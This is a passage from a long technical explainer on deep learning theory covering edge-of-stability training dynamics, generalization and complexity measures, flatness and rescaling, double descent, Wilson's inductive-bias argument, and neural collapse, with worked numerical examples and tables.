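The law applies only above a minimum learning rate, which experimenters can measure. If r is below that minimum, the sharpness never reaches 2/r and training stays stable throughout. Such rates are impractical for realistic networks. In one of the standard classifiers, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when nothing limited it. Staying below the threshold would require a learning rate of less than 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps, compared with 329 steps at a rate of 0.16. If r is large, the sharpness may already exceed 2/r when training starts.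 According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), large learning rates can then reduce the sharpness at first, before progressive sharpening returns it to 2/r.

There are also smaller deviations. With squared error the sharpness is just above 2/r, but with cross-entropy the gap is larger, and in 2021 nobody knew why. In networks whose units have a corner in their response, the sharpness sometimes levels off slightly too early. The most awkward case is batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the activations inside a network. At very small learning rates, some networks that use it levelled off at a sharpness below 2/r. The sharpness did reach 2/r at points between one step and the next, so the researchers measured it there instead. Their choice is reasonable, because a step crosses all the points in between, but they made it after seeing the mismatch and could not explain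 why only these networks needed it.

### Why training does not diverge

The quadratic calculation explains the threshold but wrongly predicts what happens beyond it. Cohen and colleagues showed this by switching from the real loss to its quadratic approximation during training. When they switched before the edge, the two loss curves almost coincided. When they switched at the edge, the loss on the approximation grew rapidly, while the real loss kept falling.

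Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the difference to the next term in the approximation, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. In a simple example, the loss is a long valley whose height above the floor is ½s(z)x², where x is the distance from the valley floor and z is the position along the valley. The curvature s depends on z, so the valley is narrower in some places than in others. The slope along the valley is ½s′(z)x², where s′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with z. This slope is zero on the floor, where x is zero, but high on either wall it pushes the parameters towards the wider part of the valley, where the curvature is lower. The swings from wall to wall cancel out, but this push doesn't, because x² is positive on both walls.

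The result is a cycle of four stages. In the first, the swings are small, and each step that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness by about rα, where α measures how strongly the two are linked. In the second, the sharpness exceeds 2/r by some amount y, and the swings grow:

new x = −(1 + ry)x

With r = 0.01 and y = 10, the factor is −1.1 again. In the third stage the swings have become large enough for the push along the valley to matter. The change in y at each step is

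r(α − βx²/2)

where β is the square of the slope of the sharpness. Once x is larger than √(2α/β), this change is negative and the sharpness falls. In the fourth stage the sharpness is below 2/r, so y is negative and the swings die down until the cycle can start again. After a change of variables, these are the equations that biologists use for predators and prey. The swings grow when there is excess sharpness to feed on, and then they use it up.

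Damian and colleagues called this mechanism self-stabilization. The parameters keep moving downhill in all the other directions, which is why the loss still falls in the long run. Gradient descent therefore behaves roughly as if it were lowering the loss while keeping the sharpness from exceeding 2/r, although the program contains no such rule. The researchers proved that their equations follow the true path closely under certain conditions. Two important conditions are that the sharpness is tending to rise and that only one direction is unstable.

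### Averaging out the swings

In practice, several directions often reach the threshold together. Their swings affect one another, and the motion is often chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) looked for the smooth path around which the swings occur, rather than trying to predict each swing. They call this path the central flow.

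The derivation is short when only one direction is unstable. x averages to zero over many swings, so the sideways part of the gradient disappears. The average of x², written σ², is not zero, so the push towards lower sharpness remains. The smoothed parameters therefore follow the ordinary gradient plus ½σ² times the slope of the sharpness. The researchers found σ² from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/r. The downward push cancels the upward tendency only when σ² is 2α/β. This is the square of the swing size at which the sharpness stops rising in the earlier equations. With several unstable directions, similar conditions also give a unique answer, which a computer can find.

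The central flow thus assumes the edge of stability and doesn't explain it. It is useful because it also predicts the path of the parameters, the size of the swings and the smoothed loss. In a Vision Transformer (an image network) trained at r = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, and a second direction reached it at around step 3,600. The actual parameters stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the path that training would take with infinitely small steps. When three directions were unstable, the flow correctly predicted the average squared swing in each, even though the individual swings looked erratic.

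The researchers tested six architectures on a subset of CIFAR-10 or on an artificial sorting task, and report that the predicted paths matched the measured ones with high accuracy. The match gets worse as the learning rate increases. In some problems, small errors in the predicted swings build up, or a large spike in the loss makes the prediction inaccurate. Both happen more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. All the networks were small, because calculating the flow takes a lot of computation. The researchers expect the flow to hold for large networks too, because the edge of stability looks the same at both scales, but that is still a guess.

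The central flow is useful for understanding a training run, but it takes too much computation to be a shortcut to the run's result. It splits the jagged loss curve into the loss on the valley floor, which never rises along the flow, and the extra loss from the swings, which is σ²/r when one direction is unstable. It also separates two effects of the learning rate, which sets both how fast the parameters move and the curvature above which training becomes unstable. A higher rate makes training faster but keeps it out of the sharper regions.

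### Why the sharpness rises

These accounts explain why the sharpness stops at 2/r, but they assume that something is pushing it up. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and the central flow paper still calls it unexplained.

Experiments have at least traced the rise in sharpness to the network's outputs becoming more sensitive to its parameters. The curvature of the loss is roughly the product of two factors: how strongly the loss curves as the outputs change, and the square of how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters. With squared error the first factor is constant, so the rise must come from the second. With cross-entropy the first factor shrinks late in training. For a choice between two categories, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only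 about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The sharpness therefore usually falls as the network becomes confident, even though the outputs are still becoming more sensitive to the parameters.

The amount of sharpening also depends on the network and the data. In the 2021 experiments, it was greater in deeper networks and with more training examples, and smaller in wider networks. The effect of width agrees with an older theoretical result that, under a particular scaling of the parameters, the curvature of an infinitely wide network hardly changes during training. But *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) omits width from its key factors because the evidence is inconsistent.

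Proofs exist for much simpler systems. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews several, including one for two-layer networks with no nonlinear units. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a tiny classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/r, if the starting parameters meet certain conditions. There, it rises because some examples move closer to the boundary between the two categories, where the loss has the most curvature. This can't be the general cause, because sharpness also rises with squared error, which has the same curvature everywhere.

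*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes conditions instead. The sharpness rises only if it would stabilize above its initial level and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase. This would be an advance if someone could calculate the stable level before training. Otherwise the first condition is nearly circular, since it says little more than that the sharpness rises when it will end up higher.

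### Momentum, small batches and adaptive methods

Hardly anyone trains networks by plain full-batch gradient descent, so the law's practical importance depends on whether it extends to other methods. The easiest extension is momentum, in which each step also includes a fraction β of the previous one. The two common versions are named after Boris Polyak and Yurii Nesterov. For r = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the calculation on a quadratic shows that Polyak's version raises the threshold to 380, while Nesterov's lowers it to about 136. These opposite shifts make momentum a demanding test of the law. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness levelled off at the predicted value for both versions and for several values of β.

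Small batches are a more serious problem. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses only a random sample of the training examples, called a batch. The sharpness still rises to 2/r with large batches, but with smaller ones it stays lower and doesn't always settle at a fixed value. In one experiment with eight examples per batch and cross-entropy loss, it fell during most of the run, long before the network became accurate. The original law therefore doesn't hold for the usual way of training.

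Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, which they call Batch Sharpness, settles at 2/r under SGD. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The ordinary sharpness is generally smaller, which fits the older observation that small batches lead to flatter regions. Although this claim replaces the quantity in a law that had failed, other laboratories can easily test it, because Batch Sharpness has a fixed definition, the predicted level is still 2/r, and the quantity describes the steps that SGD actually takes.

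Adaptive methods give each parameter its own step size. Adam, the best known, divides each step by a running measure of how large that parameter's recent gradients were. For these methods, the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after rescaling every parameter in the same way. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that with full batches this quantity settles at about 38/r. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the general formula, 2/r times (1 + β)/(1 − β), which equals 38/r when the momentum setting β has its usual value of 0.9.

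| Training method | Quantity that levels off | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/r |
| The same with Polyak momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/r |
| The same with Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)r) |
| SGD with small batches | Batch Sharpness | 2/r |
| Full-batch Adam with β = 0.9 | Preconditioned sharpness | 38/r |

Under Adam the ordinary sharpness can keep rising, because the step sizes can shrink to compensate. The central flow paper analyzes this for a simpler method that has a single adaptive step size and no momentum. Swings make the gradients larger, which reduces the step size until it averages 2 divided by the current sharpness. This is the largest stable step size, and the method reaches it without calculating the sharpness. The swings still push the parameters towards flatter regions, where larger steps are possible. When Cohen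 and colleagues removed this push from their equations, training moved into sharper regions and became slower in the long run.

### What sharpness means, and to whom

Sharpness is exactly defined, and a computer can estimate it without writing out the full matrix of second derivatives. Its meaning is clear to anyone who trains networks, because 2 divided by the sharpness is the largest stable learning rate at the current parameters.

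However, this meaning concerns the training process, not what the network has learned. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its output is a × b times its input. It is trained on a single example with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². With a = b = 1, the loss is zero and the sharpness is 4. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the loss is also zero and the network gives the same answer to every input, but the sharpness is just over 200. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable around the first pair of values and slightly unstable around the second.

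At the edge of stability, we can learn even less about an individual network from its sharpness, because the sharpness depends mostly on the learning rate. At r = 0.01, it is about 200 whether the network classifies photographs or predicts text. Measuring how strongly training pushes the sharpness against the limit would be more informative, since *SGD at the Edge of Stability* connects progressive sharpening with changes in the network's internal representations. But we still wouldn't know what those representations contain.

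The law matters most to people who design or run training methods. A loss that rises for a few steps does not necessarily mean the learning rate is bad. The law also undermines an old rule that the ideal learning rate is 1 divided by the current sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues tried this rule on one network in 2021, it did worse than keeping the rate fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, because the rule kept reducing the rate as the sharpness rose. For theorists, the law means that proofs which assume a sharpness below 2/r don't apply to full-batch training at practical learning rates. The law does not directly predict how well a network will perform, and its discoverers did not claim that sharpness is related to error on new data.

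## Predicting error on new data: complexity measures and double descent

Two networks can both classify every training photograph correctly and still do very differently on new ones. Scaling formulas predict the loss of a well-trained network of a given size, but they don't predict which of these two will do better. For decades researchers have looked for a quantity that does, and that can be computed from a network and its training examples without new data. They call the candidates complexity measures or generalization measures. Most are based on the idea that a network that fits its examples in a simple way has probably learned a real pattern, while a complicated fit may only reproduce accidents of the sample.

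### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory applies this idea to a whole class of models rather than a single trained one. A model class contains every function that an architecture can compute with some setting of its parameters, and the capacity of the class is its ability to fit arbitrary data. The best-known measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, using two labels. Straight lines can do this for three points in a plane, producing all eight labelings, as long as the points aren't in a row. They can't do it for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

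Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a sine wave whose only parameter is its frequency. With a high enough frequency, the wave can produce any labels on a suitable set of points, however many there are, so its VC dimension is infinite.

Classical generalization bounds use capacity to limit the gap between training error and test error. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, a low training error guarantees a low test error.

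Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could be why neural networks work. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and replaced every label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". Then they trained standard networks on these labels without changing any hyperparameters. The table shows the results without regularization (techniques added to training to discourage overfitting). With the real labels, all four networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

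| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

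The networks memorized nearly all the random labels, and on new photographs they did no better than guessing among the ten categories. The essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* reports that random labels increased training time by a factor of only 1.5 to 3.5. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories, a larger network learned 95 per cent of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks were still learning the remaining pattern while they memorized the random labels.

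This rules out any explanation based on the model class alone. The class is the same for real and random labels, so any bound computed from it is the same too. To hold for the random labels, the bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points, so it also allows that gap for the real labels, where the first network's actual gap was 14 points. The argument also applies to uniform stability, a measure of how much the result of training can change when one example is replaced, because its definition does not depend on the labels.

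A theorem in the same work makes the result less surprising. It shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. Each photograph in these experiments had 2,352 numbers, so about 102,000 weights would be enough, less than a tenth of what the smallest network in the table had.

Regularization raised the Inception network's test accuracy by only about 3 points, to 89 per cent. The choice of architecture made a much larger difference. This suggests that networks don't generalize mainly because regularization keeps them to a small, simple part of their class.

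The experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the trained parameters, because the parameters differ between real and random labels. One such measure is the norm of the parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, many settings fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. But Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller norm does not reliably mean a smaller error. A model of this kind had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent on images of handwritten digits. After a standard transformation of the images, the norm rose to 390 while the error halved to 0.6 per cent. The transformation also changes the scale of the inputs, which makes the two norms somewhat harder to compare, but a measure that works only on one scale is of limited use.

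Theorists then proved bounds on test error that depend on the norms of a trained network's layers. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these bounds typically allow an error of 100 per cent for networks that fit their training data perfectly. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter found that several of the bounds rose as they added training data, even though the actual test error fell.

### Flatness and the rescaling problem

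Flatness is the most persistent of the candidates. A solution is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little, and sharp if it doesn't. The argument for flatness dates from the 1990s and is based on description length. If the loss stays low despite an error of 0.1 in a parameter, one decimal place is enough to write that parameter down, but if it stays low only for errors up to 0.00001, you need five. A flat solution therefore has a shorter description and is simpler in that sense. Experiments also supported the idea. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) accept that the solutions that generalize well in practice tend to be flatter, but show that the usual definitions of flatness can't explain this.

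In the earlier example of a network whose output was a × b times its input, raising one weight and lowering the other changed the sharpness but none of the answers. Dinh and colleagues show that the same is true of networks built from the most common kind of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one such unit and two weights computes

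output = b × max(0, a × input)

Suppose its only training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6. For positive a, the loss is (2ab − 6)², which is zero whenever ab = 3. At any such point, the sharpness is 8(a² + b²).

| a | b | Output for input 5 | Output for input −5 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 15 | 0 | about 800 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 15 | 0 | about 80,000 |

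The last network is a thousand times as sharp as the first but has the same error on any test set. In larger networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by some number and dividing those of the next layer by the same number also changes the sharpness without changing the error. So for every good solution, there is an equally good one that is as sharp as we like.

Other definitions of flatness also fail. One measures the size of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant. In the example, this region follows the curve ab = 3, which is infinitely long. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region is infinite around any minimum of such a network (unless a whole layer of weights is zero), so by this definition all minima are equally flat.

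This example refutes the claim that flatter solutions generalize better only if the claim covers all possible parameter settings, and training does not reach all of them. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant here, so a network that starts with similar values of a and b never gets near 100 and 0.03. Flatness could still predict error among networks trained in the same way. But the relation would depend on the training method, and at the edge of stability the sharpness depends mostly on the learning rate.

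Several papers try to modify the measure so that rescaling doesn't change it. The simplest modification, from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), multiplies the curvature by the squared norm of the weights. In the example, the curvature in the direction of a is 8b², and multiplying it by a² gives 8a²b², which is 72 in every row of the table. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops a measure that doesn't change when whole layers are rescaled or, if the network is written in a suitable form, when single units are. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) still calls the general problem unsolved, because the metrics can change under other kinds of rescaling. Invariance to rescaling also isn't enough to make a measure a good predictor, since the number of layers is invariant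 too and nobody expects it to predict test error on its own.

A more radical repair is to ignore the parameters and look only at the function. Shuofeng Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning* (2025), uses P(f), the probability that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes the function f. The three networks in the table compute the same function, so they have the same P(f). The thesis reports that log P(f) predicts generalization across architectures and training algorithms, whereas changing the optimizer or rescaling the parameters can change common flatness measures almost arbitrarily. P(f) is easy to interpret because a high value means that the architecture produces the function easily. It is harder to measure because no one can draw enough random networks to see a particular function appear, so the thesis approximates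 it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that very wide random networks approach.

### Testing many measures at once

Most researchers who proposed a measure had tested it on only a few networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 image networks, systematically varying the common hyperparameters, and computed over 40 measures for these networks.

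Jiang and colleagues varied the settings systematically to separate causes from coincidences. Suppose test error falls as networks get wider, and a proposed measure is effectively 1 divided by the width. Across networks of different widths, the measure would follow test error closely, but it would be useless for choosing between two networks of the same width. An experimenter can discover this only by changing one setting at a time. The researchers reported that some measures failed, surprisingly, while others looked promising.

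A year later, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) put 24 measures derived from the same collection through a more stringent test. It checked only whether a measure rises when the generalization error rises, not whether it predicts the size of the error. It made 1.6 million of these comparisons, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The comparisons were grouped into environments, each a particular set of training conditions. For each of the 24 measures, there was at least one environment in which it always got the direction wrong.

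The averages used in the earlier comparison can hide this. A measure that ranks 95 per cent of pairs correctly in nine environments and none in the tenth would average 85.5 per cent, but an engineer who relied on it in the tenth would choose the worse network every time. That failure would rule the measure out as a law, just as Boyle's law would have been rejected if compressing a gas reliably lowered its pressure under some ordinary conditions.

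A law can have a limited range of validity, so failure in a single environment would not be enough to reject a measure if someone could say in advance where it fails. Boyle's law, for example, fails at high pressure, but an engineer can check the pressure with a gauge. On the house numbers alone, some complexity measures were quite robust in 90 per cent of environments, but nobody has found a comparable way to tell in advance where such measures will fail.

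Shuofeng Zhang's thesis proposes a systematic way to find where complexity measures fail, which he calls a fragility audit. One test makes small changes to the training recipe that barely affect the test error, such as switching optimizers, and checks whether the measure also stays about the same. Another continues training after the network has fitted all its examples, to see whether the measure keeps drifting when the error doesn't. A third makes the task harder, for example by corrupting labels, and checks whether the measure responds. Many popular measures fail these tests. The thesis also derives formulas for how norms change with the amount of data in simple models. The formulas show that two similar-looking norms can behave quite differently, and that the same norm may be informative in one situation and misleading in another.

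Stability on its own is easy to achieve, however. In *Position* (2025), a paper on the same subject as one of the thesis's chapters, the number of parameters gets a perfect fragility score of zero because changing the learning rate does not change the number of parameters.

The measure that performed best in the audits was a marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a random function, drawn from a Gaussian process representing the architecture, would give exactly the training labels. Real labels have a much higher marginal likelihood than random ones, so the measure responds to the difficulty of the task. But part of its stability comes from depending only on the data and the architecture, not on the trained parameters, so it can't distinguish a well-trained network from a badly trained one of the same design. It comes closer to measuring how well an architecture suits a dataset,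 which is useful but was not the original goal of the search.

A held-out test set is a very strong alternative to all these measures. If a network's true error is 14 per cent, an estimate from 10,000 held-out photographs will nearly always be within 0.7 percentage points of it. This requires only one pass through the network, and rescaling is not a concern. A complexity measure is therefore worth having only if it does something a test set can't, such as predicting the error before training or explaining it afterwards.

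### Double descent

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the classical prediction that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a network grows. In this view, a network with too few parameters can't represent the pattern in the data, so its test error is high. Adding parameters lowers the error at first, but past some point the network begins to fit noise and the error rises again.

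In 2019 Belkin and colleagues pointed out that the curve often continues. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. Beyond it the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues found this pattern, called double descent, in small neural networks and in quite different methods, such as collections of decision trees. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to 1989.

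Linear models show where the peak comes from. Suppose we have 100 training examples whose labels contain some random noise, and we predict each label from a weighted sum of d features, where the features are independent random numbers. If d is less than 100, we choose the weights with the smallest squared error. If d is more than 100, many choices fit perfectly and we take the one with the smallest norm. A standard calculation gives the extra error on new examples that is due to the noise:

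- for d below 99: d/(99 − d) times the variance of the noise
- for d above 101: 100/(d − 101) times the variance of the noise

| Number of features | Extra error (multiples of the noise variance) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When there are about as many features as examples, few choices of weights fit all the labels exactly. Fitting the noise in those labels can require very large weights, which make predictions for new examples erratic. With 1,000 features, many choices of weights reproduce the same noise, and the one with the smallest norm spreads it over many small weights that add little error. But the smallest-norm solution also misses part of the real pattern, so whether the total error falls below its first minimum depends on how informative the additional features are.

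The double-descent curve is therefore a real regularity with a known cause, at least in simple models, but its shape is not universal. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on how the data and the training algorithm interact. By contrast, Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Curth and colleagues recovered the classical U for several methods other than deep learning by plotting error against an effective number of parameters instead of the actual number. As with the Reynolds number, a relation may look strange only because it is plotted against the wrong quantity.

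### Effective model complexity

The best-known attempt to find the right measure of complexity for deep networks is *Deep Double Descent* (2020), by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. (Nakkiran later recommended Boyle's law as a model for the field.) The paper reports the second descent in modern networks and defines a measure called effective model complexity. It applies to a whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. A procedure's effective model complexity is the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero.

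They proposed that test error depends on how this number compares with the number of training examples. If it is much smaller or much larger, any change that increases the effective complexity should lower the test error. If the two are about equal, the same change may raise it. Training for longer increases the effective complexity just as enlarging the network does, so test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. More data can also raise test error. Suppose a procedure can fit at most 20,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, its effective complexity is far above the number of examples, but adding another 15,000 makes the two equal, which is where test error peaks.

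Unlike the VC dimension, this quantity depends on the labels, because noisy labels are harder to fit in a limited time. The random-label experiment is therefore not an objection to it. It also has a stated measurement procedure and is easy to explain. But we can't calculate it from the design of the network. We have to train the network on datasets of different sizes until it no longer fits them, which takes more compute than training it once and measuring the test error.

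A quantity found by experiment can still support a law if we can measure it once and reuse the result, or measure it on a small system and extrapolate. Chemists find a substance's melting point by melting a sample, and the result holds for every other sample of that substance. Scaling laws use constants measured on small training runs to forecast the results of large ones. Effective model complexity has no comparable rule for applying a measurement to another architecture, dataset or training time, so each new case needs its own experiment.

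The proposal is also vague where it matters most. It doesn't specify how close to zero the training error must be or how wide the region around the threshold is, and within that region it allows the test error to rise or fall. Almost any result near the threshold is therefore compatible with it. The proposal is loose but still testable, because a result far from the threshold could count against it.

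People can use the idea without measuring the quantity. If a network's training error has only just reached zero, the network is probably near the peak in test error, and a clearly larger one may do better. This advice matters less for large language models such as Chinchilla, which usually have fewer parameters than training tokens.

### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson argues that none of this is specific to neural networks or requires a new theory. In his view, a model generalizes well if it can represent almost anything but prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on what the model can represent.

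His main example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150. Training minimizes the misfit to the data plus a penalty on the coefficients, and the penalty grows with the power:

penalty = γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

where γ is greater than 1 and wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial will be nearly straight, because higher powers cost more and aren't needed. If the labels are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits them anyway. This is the same behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found in neural networks, in a model that a student could program. Wilson also repeats their experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process in place of a network, and gets the same pattern of perfect training accuracy and gradually declining test accuracy.

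He also claims that old theorems already cover these cases. One of them applies to any list of possible models, provided that we give each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data and that the weights add up to no more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and the test error means the true average over new examples. The size of the model class does not appear in this formula. What matters is the weight of the one model that training found. A natural choice is to give more weight to models that a computer can store in a smaller file. A model that takes up C bits then adds about 0.69 × C to the numerator.

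Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and we can compress it to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its test error is about 24 per cent. If the labels are random, the compressed file must typically hold at least about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the photographs could use the network to recover every label. The bound is then above 100 per cent, so it places no limit on the error. Zhang and colleagues had written that no precise formal measure was known under which these enormous models are simple, and Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure. The bounds can also be fairly tight. Wilson cites one that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability.

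Wilson studies double descent using effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss is sharply curved. Each direction with curvature λ contributes λ/(λ + α), where α is a constant. With α = 1, a curvature of 100 contributes about 0.99 and a curvature of 0.01 contributes about 0.01. As he widened an image network, the effective dimensionality rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell, closely following the test loss during the second descent. His explanation is that once many solutions fit the training data perfectly, adding parameters increases the volume of flat solutions faster than that of sharp ones, so training is more likely to end in a flat one.

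This account relies on flatness again, so it also faces the rescaling problem. Wilson concedes that rescaling changes the effective dimensionality and that flat solutions don't always generalize better, but he considers the connection between flatness and generalization real because flat solutions are easier to compress. The argument about volume also needs a limit on which parameter values count, such as the range of starting values. Dinh and colleagues showed that without a limit, the region around every minimum has infinite volume.

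According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, researchers believe that double descent results from the training algorithm's implicit bias toward certain solutions. Wilson thinks this bias can help but isn't necessary. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random, without gradient descent, until they found networks with low training loss. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If that also holds for large networks, the bias toward simple solutions must come mostly from the architecture. But guessing works only for very small problems, so the experiment can't easily be extended.

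Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a deeper objection. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a model class with generalization whatever the data are like, but the researchers know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. How simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make a short description long. Wilson's bound is valid for any weights chosen in advance, but it is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have high weights, which is an assumption about the world that appealing to Occam's razor doesn't justify.

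Both sides are right about different questions. If someone compresses a trained network to a small file, the theorem guarantees a low error, assuming only that the data are a fair sample. The theorem doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs or text are so compressible. Wilson's partial answer is that real data have a lot of structure and that networks, especially large ones, tend to learn functions with short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues would reply that this is exactly what needs explaining.

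The bound is also of limited use for choosing between networks. It gives only an upper limit on the error rate, so a network with a bound of 17 per cent may well make more errors than one with a bound of 25 per cent.

Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks tend more strongly toward compressible solutions, and says researchers are only beginning to understand how size and other factors produce this tendency. He also doesn't claim that his polynomial could compete with a neural network at recognizing photographs. A polynomial uses fixed building blocks, the powers of x, whereas a network learns its own. A network can learn to treat two pictures of faces turned at the same angle as similar even if hardly any of their pixels match. Other methods can learn such similarities too, but networks do it unusually efficiently with images, sound and text, and Wilson writes that it isn't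 entirely clear why.

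## Inside trained networks: class geometry and human-named features

A network's activations show what it has learned to treat as similar. An image classifier turns each photograph into a list of numbers, the activations of its last hidden layer, and its final layer uses this list to compute a score for each class. A list of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers can study how the points for different photographs are arranged. A precise geometrical law describes this arrangement, but it contains almost no information about what the photographs show. Mechanistic interpretability researchers often start instead with properties that people can name, such as whether a text is in French, and then try to measure them.

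### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had learned to classify essentially every training photograph correctly. The training error can't fall any further at that stage, but the loss can, because the network can still become more confident. The researchers observed four changes, which they called neural collapse:

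- The points for photographs of the same class draw together until they nearly coincide with their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally distant from their common centre. Seen from there, every pair of means forms the same angle, and that angle is as wide as possible. This arrangement is called a simplex.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
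- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from their centre, is −1/(C − 1). For three classes this is −1/2, so the means are 120 degrees apart. With the centre at the origin, they could be at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand. Like the edge-of-stability law, this law has no fitted constants.

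Suppose the network maps a new photograph to the point (0.8, 0.3) in the three-class example. If the final weights equal the class means, the scores are 0.80, −0.14 and −0.66, so the network assigns the photograph to the first class. The distances to the three means are 0.36, 1.42 and 1.75, which give the same ranking because the nearest mean always gets the highest score when all the means have the same length. Papyan and colleagues prove a more general result. If the first two properties hold and the final layer is the best linear classifier for the collapsed points, by either of two standard criteria, then the other two properties follow, so the four properties are closer to two independent findings than to four.

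The 120-degree angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because any three arrows of equal length that add up to zero are 120 degrees apart, and measuring from the common centre guarantees that they add up to zero. More generally, Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if C centred means have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(C − 1), however they are arranged. For example, if four means lie at the corners of a square, each has cosines of 0, 0 and −1 with the other three. The average is −1/3, as predicted, but a square is not a simplex (for four classes, that would be a tetrahedron). Abrahao retracts earlier claims that relied on this average.

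This objection does not undermine the 2020 evidence, because Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the cosines varied between pairs and how far each pair's cosine was from the predicted value. The average deviation would be 0.44 for the square, but it moved towards zero in their networks.

They trained 480 networks on seven standard image datasets, using three families of architecture and 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination of dataset and architecture. For each of the 21 combinations, they examined how the network with the lowest final test error had changed during training. The class means became more equal in length and in the angles between them, the variation within classes shrank, and the final-layer weights approached the class means. These trends continued long after the training error had reached zero. Every training set had the same number of images in each class,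 and they did not follow the common practice of altering images to create extra examples.

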